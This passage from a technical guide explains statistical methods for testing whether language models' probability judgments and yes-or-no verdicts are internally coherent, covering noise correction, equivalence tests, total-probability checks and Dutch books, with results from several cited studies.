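The likelihood-ratio test extends the same idea to yes-or-no verdicts and pairwise choices. The likelihood is the probability a fitted model assigns to the verdicts that occurred. If the simpler model is right, twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two models follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. In the tram example the statistic is 200 × ln(60/40) = 81.1, against a 5% threshold of 9.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, the fixed rule needs one adjustable number, c, which describes how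 noisy the judge is near the threshold. If the prompt tells the judge to pass replies that average at least 7, the fixed-rule model sets the log-odds of a pass to c × (average − 7).

BIC can also compare models that aren't nested, such as one that sets the overall mark to the average of the component marks and one that sets it to the lowest. The models must predict the same cases on the same scale, so a BIC computed on log probabilities can't be compared directly with one computed on log-odds.

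Held-out log-loss is the best guide when the freer models are very flexible or when prediction is the goal. The loss for each held-out case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual verdict. If the model gave an 80% chance of a pass, the loss is 0.22 when the judge passes the reply and 1.61 when it doesn't. A model that has fitted noise will have a higher loss on new cases than a simpler one.

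In Sunkavalli's essay audit, a flexible curve produced larger errors on new essays than simpler adjustments did, although the audit converted the judges' totals to the human scale instead of comparing overall marks with component marks. With 100 human-marked essays to fit on, the average error on new essays was 191 points out of 1,000 with no adjustment, 160 with a shift, 154 with a shift and a rescaling, and 178 with the more flexible curve.

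Medical statisticians compare a similar series of models when they apply a risk formula at a new hospital. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, tested a formula that predicts the outcomes of pregnancies of unknown location. Their procedure compares the fully refitted formula with the original, then with a shifted version, then with a rescaled one, and stops at the first simpler version that doesn't fit significantly worse. Running every test at the 5% level keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Rescaling greatly improved the predictions, but the procedure still selected the formula with refitted weights.

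In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, however, neither constant refitting nor this kind of testing procedure ever performed better than simple recalibration, and both often needed much more data. A tester should use the nested tests to find out whether a judge breaks a rule, but rely on the held-out score when the goal is to predict the judge's next verdict.

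### How noise makes a coherent model fail

All of these comparisons treat the component judgments as exact, although a model's answers vary from call to call. Noise in the component judgments biases the slopes and can make a perfectly coherent model fail the check, whereas noise in the overall judgment only adds scatter.

Suppose a model has a stable view of each component and always multiplies correctly, but the answers the tester collects in separate calls differ from those views by chance. Where a reported component is unusually high, part of the reason is often luck. The verdict comes from another call and doesn't share that luck, so it rises by less than the reported component does. With uncorrelated components,

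estimated slope = true slope × reliability

where reliability is the stable part's share of the variance. If the stable part of each logarithm has a variance of 0.20 and the noise has a variance of 0.05, the reliability is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, and a true slope of 1 appears as 0.8. The intercept is wrong as well. If each logarithm averages −0.5, it appears as −0.3 instead of 0.

Suppose the verdicts also have a noise variance of 0.1. With 200 cases, the RSS would be about 50 for the fixed-rule model and 43 for the free-weight model. F would be about 7.8, well above the threshold of 2.4, so the test would reject a model that follows the rule exactly. A larger sample makes this worse. With 2,000 cases, F would be about 69.

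Reliability can be lower than 0.8. The single scores in *The Coin Flip Judge?* are noisy enough that a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.58 for one judge and 0.77 for the other. When components are correlated, noise in one also distorts the slopes of the others.

Noise that averages zero leaves the average gap in logarithms at zero, so an average gap well away from zero is evidence of a real departure from the rule. But slopes below 1 with an average gap of zero could come either from noise or from a model whose verdicts really are too close to the middle.

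### Repeats and a second set of answers

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for each component several times and average the logarithms of its answers. If one answer has a reliability of 0.8, the average of four has a reliability of 0.94, so a true slope of 1 appears as 0.94.

Repeated questions should be worded differently each time. Kishore's simulation separates variation between runs from variation between prompts. For a test of a single language model, his variance figures imply a reliability of 0.84 for one answer, 0.90 for five runs of one prompt, and 0.96 for one run of each of five prompts. The agreement between runs of one prompt was 0.93, so using that figure as the reliability would underestimate the noise. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe any real model.

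Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, doesn't solve the problem either. In Sunkavalli's audit, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. But lowering it doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording, and repeating a single prompt can't reveal that effect.

A second set of answers can remove the bias without a large number of repeats. The tester asks for every component again, in separate calls and different words, and uses the second answers as an *instrument* for the first. An instrument is a variable that tracks the stable part of a noisy measurement but not its noise. With one component, the corrected slope is

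covariance of the second answer with the verdict / covariance of the second answer with the first

In the example, both covariances equal 0.20, the variance of the stable part, because independent noise doesn't affect either one. The corrected slope is therefore 1. Ordinary regression divides 0.20 by 0.25, the full variance of the first answer, giving a slope of 0.8. The tester can then swap the roles of the two sets of answers and combine the results to make full use of both.

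*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) applies this method to scores that two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, gave to occupations, and uses each model's scores as an instrument for the other's in an equation for wages. It also estimates the bias from how much the two sets of scores disagree:

reliability = 1 − variance of the difference / (2 × variance of one score)

For the tram answers, that is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8. But a coherence test can't use a second language model's answers, because it measures how well one model's answers agree with each other.

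This makes independent noise harder to guarantee. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) warns that the method can fail if both measurements come from the same pretrained model and their errors are correlated. If both wordings shared half of the noise variance in the tram answers, the denominator would be 0.225 and the slope would appear to be 0.89. A question that the model misreads the same way every time would cause a similar error. The second set of answers therefore needs different wording, and neither set should come from the same call as the verdict.

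### Why irrelevant features can seem to matter

Noise also makes the last step of the ladder misleading. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation between sales and deaths (−0.02), but controlling instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream falsely appeared to matter 92% of the time.

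A judge's completeness score could have the same role as the heat ratings. Complete replies tend to be longer, so if the score measures the judge's view of completeness only roughly, length carries some of the missing information and appears to affect the overall mark even when it doesn't. Higher reliability reduces the problem but may not remove it. For a reliability of 0.8 and an intended false-positive rate of 5%, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate an actual rate of 9% with 300 cases and correlations of 0.4, and 25% with 30,000 cases and correlations of only 0.2.

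A tester can avoid the difficulty with author labels by attaching names to the same texts at random, so that the label can't correlate with quality, and comparing the verdicts. Length is harder to randomize because adding words usually changes the content, so for length it is more practical to correct for noise in the components.

### Showing coherence with an equivalence test

Failing to reject the fixed rule is not evidence of coherence. With a dozen cases and noisy answers, almost any judge would pass. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, objected to the same practice in ecology, where a weak test made it easier to declare a model valid. They recommended assuming that the model is unacceptable until the data show otherwise.

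An equivalence test does this. The tester first sets a margin, the largest departure from the rule that would be too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. If both are at the 5% level, the coefficient passes when its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Here are four possible results for a slope that should be 1, with a margin from 0.9 to 1.1:

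| Estimated slope | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test rejects 1? | Passes as equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.67 to 1.33 | no | no |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.92 to 1.02 | no | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.93 to 0.97 | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.77 to 0.83 | yes | no |

In the top row, the estimate is exactly right but too imprecise to support any conclusion. In the third row, the slope clearly differs from 1, but by an amount the tester had already decided to ignore. The bottom row could come from a coherent model whose component judgments have a reliability of 0.8, so the tester has to correct for noise before running the equivalence test.

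*Determining Negligible Associations in Regression* (Alter and Counsell, 2023) shows how to run equivalence tests on the coefficients of a multiple regression. For the chain rule, the intercept and all three slopes must pass. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* regresses the observed values on the predicted ones and tests the intercept and the slope. This simpler approach suits the second step of the ladder.

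Testers should choose the margin themselves rather than rely on software defaults. The code for that regression test, *equiv.boot.lm.R* (2005), allows 25% on either side for both coefficients by default, so a slope of 0.8 could pass. Even a 10% margin can be too loose for rare events. If all three slopes are 0.9 and the intercept is 0, an implied verdict of 0.21 becomes 0.25, but an implied verdict of 0.01 becomes 0.016, which is 58% higher. A tester who cares about rare events should work out what the margin allows at those probabilities before accepting it.

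Researchers also have to choose the margin before seeing the data. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) set a margin of 0.30 points on a five-point scale before checking whether people found pairs of answers equally good, and the average ratings of 250 pairs passed on every dimension. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculated the smallest margin each result would have passed, and treated those margins only as limits on how large an effect could be. In one comparison with 20 cases, the estimated effect was 0.06 standard deviations, but the data could rule out only effects larger than 0.26.

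### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, compared simple and freer models to test whether one number per case, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief, could account for its answers to 16 different prompts. They tested nine language models on 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produces the higher average outcome.

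One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the 13 decision prompts gave a threshold in one of three forms. For example, a prompt might tell the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%, offer a bet that wins nine points or loses one, or state that missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless screening. All three imply a threshold of 10% for someone who maximizes the average payoff.

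Nobody observes the belief directly, so the statistical model infers it from the answers. If z is the belief, the equation for yes-or-no prompt j is

log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z

where βⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The numerical probability sets the scale, because the model assumes that it equals z on average.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some cases, then used them on new cases to predict the decisions from the three probability answers and the probability answers from the decisions. They measured how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, with R-squared between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder ran each prompt only once per case, with random sampling, so some of those weaker fits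 may come from noise in the answers rather than inconsistent judgments. In a separate experiment, they repeatedly asked two of the models for probabilities on the same case. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

The study also tried loosening the simple version in two ways. One replaced its straight-line equations with flexible rising curves (splines), and the other gave each case a second hidden number. In all 27 combinations of model and domain, the predictions were nearly identical to the simple version's. This supports the simple account, but the comparison wasn't an equivalence test with a preset margin. Each combination had only about 100 test cases, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

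A good fit is a free-weight result on the ladder, so it also doesn't show that a model follows its instructed thresholds. The equation has a separate αⱼ and βⱼ for every prompt and doesn't include the threshold stated in the prompt. If a model told to screen at 10% consistently screened at 30%, the regression would adjust αⱼ and fit just as well.

Smolin and Wilder therefore calculated the belief at which each fitted equation predicts a 50% chance of a yes, and compared it with the instructed threshold for three of the models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the instructed threshold. The weaker models' thresholds were further away and also changed with the form of the instruction. The probability at which models accepted a bet was often higher than the probability at which they took the equivalent decision, which could reflect an aversion to risk. The numerical answers set the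 scale of z, so a mismatch could also mean that the stated probability is inaccurate and the decision is sound.

Another of their analyses comes closer to a fixed rule. It includes the instructed threshold, τ, and uses the same two coefficients for every prompt:

log-odds of yes = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

This equation also predicted the most capable models' decisions well in domains and forms of instruction it hadn't been fitted to, with an R-squared of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Their decisions therefore change regularly with the instructed threshold. But α is free, so the equation would perfectly fit even a model that always used twice the instructed odds, screening at 18% when told 10%. To test whether a model uses the threshold it was given, one would set α to 0, leave β free to describe the noise, and check whether the held-out log-loss gets worse.

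*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a series of decisions with rising thresholds, instead of fitting a threshold, and finds where the answer switches from yes to no. A model that answers yes at 30% and no at 40% is acting on a probability between the two, so its stated probability should fall in that range. Stated probabilities matched decisions more closely for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than for Llama 4 or for Qwen 3.6 without reasoning.

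## Testing final probabilities against component probabilities

When the overall verdict is a probability, probability theory supplies the combination rule, so a tester doesn't have to choose or estimate it. The chain rule covers verdicts like the one on the tram line, where several things must all happen. Two other tests cover many more cases. One splits an event into cases according to some unknown fact and uses the law of total probability to compare the model's direct answer with the sum over those cases. The other, the Dutch book test, takes any set of related probabilities and calculates whether a bettor could use them to make a guaranteed profit.

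### The law of total probability

If exactly one of the possibilities z₁, z₂ and so on is true, then

P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X given z₁) + P(z₂) × P(X given z₂) + …

LawZero, an AI safety organization, has proposed a predictor whose training penalizes disagreement between the two sides of the equation. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven leading models already satisfy this law without such training.

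One of the test items asks whether a textile plant will close. Three news sources have reported on the question, and the Vigoum Gazette says that the plant will stay open. The prompt states how often such claims are true, how often careful and careless sources are right, and how well each source has done before. It doesn't state whether the Gazette is careful, so the model has to infer that. The correct probabilities are

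- 0.258 that the Gazette is careful, and 0.742 that it is careless
- 0.114 that the plant closes if the Gazette is careful
- 0.374 that the plant closes if the Gazette is careless

The probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The test uses only the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two cases involving the Gazette, 0.10 and 0.35 for closure in those cases, and 0.35 for closure overall. Its component answers imply an overall probability of 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.25, which differs from its stated 0.35 by 0.48 in log-odds.

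Potash asked for each probability in a separate call. The unknown fact in each item also had to make a noticeable difference. If the plant's chance of closing were 0.3 whether or not the Gazette was careful, the sum would be 0.3 whatever the model believed about the Gazette, and the test would be too easy to pass.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A gap in one set of answers may disappear when the questions are reworded. Potash therefore asked some items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that", and calculated

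- (rewording noise)² = the variance of the gap across the three wordings, averaged over cases
- (persistent incoherence)² = the square of each case's mean gap, averaged over cases, minus (rewording noise)²/3

The subtraction is necessary because averaging three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance. Suppose the variance across wordings is 0.09 and the squared mean gaps average 0.07. Noise would account for 0.03 of that, and the square root of the remaining 0.04 gives a persistent incoherence of 0.20. If the squared mean gaps averaged only 0.03, the estimate would be zero, and the model's judgments would vary with wording but be coherent on average.

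Persistent incoherence can be a bias that all cases share, or it can differ from case to case. Its square is the square of the average gap plus the variance of the stable gaps. The method can't distinguish incoherence from a misunderstanding that all three wordings cause, because rewording doesn't remove the gap in either case.

### Results for seven models

| Model | Mean absolute gap | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
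|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

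The mean gap covers 90 items in one wording, while persistent incoherence covers 83 cases in three wordings. Because persistent incoherence squares the gaps, a few large ones can push it above the mean gap, as happened with DeepSeek, whose median gap was only 0.013.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct answers differed from those implied by their component probabilities by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and the results aren't enough to determine which of the two is more coherent. GLM and Gemini had the same mean gap, but Gemini's gaps stayed away from zero as the wording changed, while GLM's mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over wordings would remove much of GLM's gap.

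In most models, the persistent incoherence varied from case to case. Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.14 above the implied ones and Gemini's were 0.11 below. But in every model except GLM, an offset shared across cases accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent incoherence, so correcting all of a model's answers by the same amount would remove little of their incoherence.

Gaps were almost zero when an item was a plain calculation with every number given. They were largest for claims with several linked sub-claims described only in words such as "usually", where the mean gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The verbal descriptions alone weren't the main difficulty, because the same two models had mean gaps of only 0.08 and 0.11 on verbal descriptions of a mechanical fault with three possible causes.

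In one numerical item, DeepSeek received counts for 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line and had to estimate the probability that a random battery would keep its capacity *if* it were charged slowly. It correctly gave the older line's share as 0.54 and the lines' success rates under slow charging as 0.79 and 0.39, which together imply 0.605. Its direct answer was instead 0.6735, the success rate among batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. Most of those came from the older line, so that rate doesn't answer the question.

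Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the fewest reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words), but the seven models differ in many other ways and ran at different effort settings. A better comparison is between the three wordings of the same question given to the same model. Across these wordings, the correlations between reasoning length and coherence were between −0.08 and 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero.

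### Which answer to trust when they disagree

Potash's items have computable answers, so the study could also measure the error in each direct answer. Within every model, cases with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Part of that relation is arithmetic, as Potash notes. If the direct and implied answers are 1.0 apart in log-odds, at least one of them must be 0.5 or more from the truth. If the two answers had unrelated, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the size of the gap would still correlate with the size of the direct answer's error at about 0.46. Real errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure, so arithmetic may not explain everything. Even so, the correlations are weak evidence that incoherence is a sign of deeper confusion. They are useful because a tester can measure the gap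 without knowing the truth. A small gap is less informative, since direct answers with gaps below 0.1 still had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41.

A large gap shows that something is wrong but not which answer to discard. For cases with gaps above 0.5, the average errors were

| Model | Cases | Error of direct answer | Error of implied answer | Implied answer nearer the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
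| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

The implied answer was usually better for Gemini and usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. DeepSeek mainly misjudged the unknown fact itself, such as whether a source was careful. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus had only two and four such cases. The samples are small (Gemini's 64% is 16 of 25 cases), and some of the apparent error on the verbal items comes from a different reading of "usually". Across all cases, whether the gap was large or small, the implied answer was nearer the truth 39% to 49% of the time, so breaking a question into parts did not generally make these models more accurate.

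### Dutch books

The total-probability test checks one equation at a time, so a set of answers can pass many separate checks and still be impossible as a whole. Suppose a model gives each of three bids for a contract a 0.5 chance of winning, and gives each pair of bids a zero chance of both winning. The answers about any two bids are consistent, since their chances add up to 1. But the chances of all three add up to 1.5, which is impossible when only one bid can win.

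A Dutch book test finds such conflicts by treating each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor may buy or sell any ticket at that price. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money for the bettor whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that this is useful for testing models because a set of answers that passes can't fail any other test of the probability axioms.

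Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day. They write z for the return divided by the standard deviation of the stock's recent returns. A model gave these probabilities:

- 0.4000 that z is at least −1 but below 0
- 0.3833 that z is at least 0 but below 1
- 0.8167 that z is at least −1 but below 1

The third event happens exactly when one of the other two does, so its probability should be 0.7833. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges, paying 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If z lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third on one narrow range and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps 0.0111 in either case.

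With many events, a computer can find the best set of bets by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The tester lists every outcome the events can distinguish. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and let bᵢ be the stake on event i, with negative stakes for sales. The program finds the largest v such that

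b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ⱼ − p₂) + … ≥ v for every outcome j

with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. Without that limit, a bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces this way of scaling the loss to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002.

The profit v is also the smallest amount by which each stated probability must be allowed to move for the whole set to become coherent. In the example, raising the probabilities of the narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide one by the same amount gives 0.4111 + 0.3944 = 0.8056, up to rounding.

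The measure v understates conflicts between rare events because it is in units of probability. If a model gives 0.010 to an event and 0.001 to a broader event that includes it, the answers conflict by a factor of ten, but the profit is only 0.0045. The profit is larger, 0.025, for answers of 0.55 and 0.50, which differ by a factor of only 1.1. Paleka and colleagues avoid this by having the bettor trade against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. If a model gives an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the guaranteed profit is about 0.010, which is also their threshold for a failed check. For 0.89 and 0.01, which also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, the profit is 0.057.

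### Incoherence in stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to 15 models and 100 stock-days (one stock on one date). They gave each model the stock's last 60 daily returns, rescaled to a standard deviation of one, but not the company's name. The model then gave, in separate sessions, a probability for each of the 14 events that can be built from four ranges of z, such as "below −1" and "not below −1".

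The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to almost a hundred times as much, 0.199, for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding doesn't explain even the smallest figure, because the models gave answers to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision could create a profit of at most 0.00005. Random variation doesn't explain it either, since 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs.

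Accuracy varied much less, with the models' Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The range is narrow partly because a stock's next move is hard to predict. If the rescaled returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would expect a score of about 0.205.

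The two rankings were nevertheless similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. One possible reason is that general ability improves both coherence and accuracy. The two are also directly linked, because for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error in every outcome. In the stock example, moving each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 lowers their total squared error by 0.0004 in every outcome. This effect is too small to matter for the most coherent models but could matter for the least coherent ones.

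Incoherence grew when the questions connected events. Asking about the returns of two stocks together, as well as separately, raised the bettor's average profit against GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower the profit, because the bettor can ignore them, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events. They call a set linked if some of its joint events add up exactly to one of its single events. Profits were higher in the linked sets than in the others, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. But the probabilities in a linked set have to satisfy an extra equation, so the difference may come from a stricter test and not from worse judgments.

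The profit also depended on which probabilities were requested together. Asking about an event and its complement in the same question lowered it, while pairing events with little logical connection raised it. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once reduced it to almost zero, about what rounding would produce. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give consistent probabilities when it sees all the questions.

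In some runs, the prompt included an irrelevant note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of these notes made the forecasts less coherent, and the worst increased the profit about tenfold. One of the most damaging gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. An anchor like this would cause incoherence if it pulled every answer toward the same number. If each probability moved a tenth of the way toward 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its complement would add up to 1.04 instead of 1. Relevant information didn't always help. A table of how often past returns fell in each range lowered the profit, but a recent headline about the company raised it, as did instructions to start from those frequencies and then apply judgment.

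### Which identities reveal the problem

A pull toward one number has different effects on different equations. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as a day being rainy and being cold. They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, including

- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
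- P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

The average deviation depended mainly on how many more plus signs than minus signs an expression had. Expressions with two of each, like the first, averaged close to zero. Those with one more plus than minus averaged above zero, and those with two more averaged higher still. Human judgments follow the same pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

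Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment in which a person recalls N examples and combines them with a prior of strength β centered on 0.5. The average stated probability is then

(N × underlying probability + β)/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by 0.10. The added amounts cancel in an expression with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, so a tester who used only such expressions could conclude that a strongly biased model was coherent on average.

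The checks also differ in how closely their violations track accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on two sets of questions. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for the two-step chain rule, but 0.20 and −0.11 for the law of total probability. A second measure of inconsistency, which compares each violation with the noise expected from random sampling, gave correlations of 0.77 and 0.06 for the law of total probability. They tested only a few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, so even the high correlations don't show that coherence improves forecasts.

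These results don't contradict Potash's, because Paleka and colleagues asked whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate, while Potash asked whether a given model's less coherent answers are less accurate.

### One conversation or several

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts on 30 scenarios built from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The scenarios tested whether the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives add up to 1, whether a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate chat, forecasts broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in one dialogue, failures fell to 10% for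 Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma-4-31B.

Those figures count small and large violations equally, and ordinary variation between calls is enough to produce slightly different probabilities for two descriptions of the same event. However, the drop is consistent with the result for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Models that output probabilities directly

Decision models read a text and return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing a reply. Companies use them to route messages or flag claims, often by combining several probabilities, so incoherent probabilities can directly change what a system does.

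Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, on 160 texts that each had exactly one of three labels. They asked Jev for the probability that each label applied and, separately, the probability that it did *not* apply. The two should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what variation between repeated calls would produce. Jev's probabilities that a label applied were also too high. They averaged 0.38, although only one label in three applied, so the probabilities for a text's three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

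The comparison model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse, by an amount that depended on how the researchers obtained the probability. When they asked it to write a number, the average miss was 0.122. When they used its internal probability of starting its reply with "yes" instead of "no", the average miss was 0.293, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A coherence test of a language model therefore partly tests the method used to obtain its probabilities.

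In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) tested Jev and a small open model called Laya, and also found that the model determined whether direct choices or rebuilt probabilities were more accurate. Each model chose a specific label directly. It also gave probabilities for broad categories and for the labels within each category, which Joy multiplied together to rebuild each label's probability. On 1,000 customer requests, using the rebuilt probabilities lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% and raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. Accuracy changed in the same directions on two other sets of questions.

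One of Jev's failures shows how a reasonable component judgment can make the implied probability wrong. For a request to pay an electricity bill, Jev gave "pay bill" a probability of 1.00 when it chose directly. When asked for the broad category, it favored "utility", an ambiguous name, and gave zero to "banking", where the dataset files bill payment. Multiplying by that zero made the rebuilt probability of "pay bill" zero. Some of Laya's incoherence may also be instability, since reordering the options changed its direct choice in more than 60% of comparisons.

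Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, ran 50 kinds of coherence check on 21 openly released decision models and counted an answer as passing if it was within 0.05 of the value the rule required. The models' overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. They did worst on negation. When the negated question asked, in effect, whether "yes" would be a false answer to the original question, the models passed 7% of the time on average.

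Feng also scored a reference program that ignores the text and gives every allowed answer the same probability. It was right 39.8% of the time, which is chance, but it scored 89.4 for coherence, higher than every real model. Its answers can't contradict each other about the text because they don't depend on it. It fails only some checks, such as those that merge two of four options into one, where it gives the merged option a probability of a third instead of a half.

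### Why a dogmatic forecaster can be coherent

A forecaster doesn't have to be vague to score perfectly on coherence. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It gives probability 1 to every event that includes this outcome and 0 to every other event. These probabilities form a valid distribution, so every identity holds. A bettor can win a great deal if the prediction is wrong, but makes nothing if it is right, because every ticket is then worth exactly its price. The guaranteed profit is therefore zero.

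On the 14 stock events, such certainty can be coherent but inaccurate. Suppose a forecaster is always certain that z will be at least 1. When z is below 1, 8 of its 14 answers are wrong by the maximum amount, for a Brier score of 0.57. Under a normal curve this would happen 84% of the time, so its average score would be about 0.48, with a Dutch book profit of zero. A forecaster that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would have a much better score of 0.25, but a Dutch book against it would guarantee a profit of 0.25, making it less coherent than any of the 15 models. It would still pass several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including negation and the law of total probability. The linear program detects the incoherence because four ranges that can't overlap would each have a probability of 0.5.

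## Testing yes-or-no verdicts for logical consistency

Many verdicts are yes or no. A help-desk reply passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, a legal claim succeeds only if each element is present, and a compound claim is true only if all its parts are. The tester uses logic to identify which combinations of answers are contradictory, then counts how often a model gives one.

### Writing the rule as a formula

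Take a simplified legal test for negligence. A defendant is liable (L) if she owed the claimant a duty of care (D), breached it (B) and caused harm by doing so (H):

L ↔ (D ∧ B ∧ H)

Here ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "if and only if". D, B and H are the *atoms*, the smallest judgments in the formula. The tester asks the model about each atom and about L in separate calls, using the same description of the case. Four yes-or-no answers can form 16 combinations, and eight of them satisfy the formula, so a model that answered at random would pass half the time.

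The formula combines two rules, and it helps to count their violations separately. A model breaks the first rule, "If she is liable, every element is present", when it finds liability without a breach, for example. It breaks the second, "If every element is present, she is liable", when it accepts all three elements but denies liability. The second rule holds only if the list of elements is complete. Real negligence law also has defences, such as the claimant's consent to the risk, and a tester who leaves them out can use only the first rule.

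A model that answers no to every question never breaks either rule. The tester should therefore also report how often the model says yes.

### Violations from random flips

A model's answers can violate the formula by chance even if its stable, underlying view is consistent. This can happen if each answer has a small, independent chance of differing from that view.

| Elements present in the stable view | Stable verdict | Violations if 5% of answers flip | Violations if 10% flip |
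|---|---|---|---|
| All three | liable | 17.8% | 31.7% |
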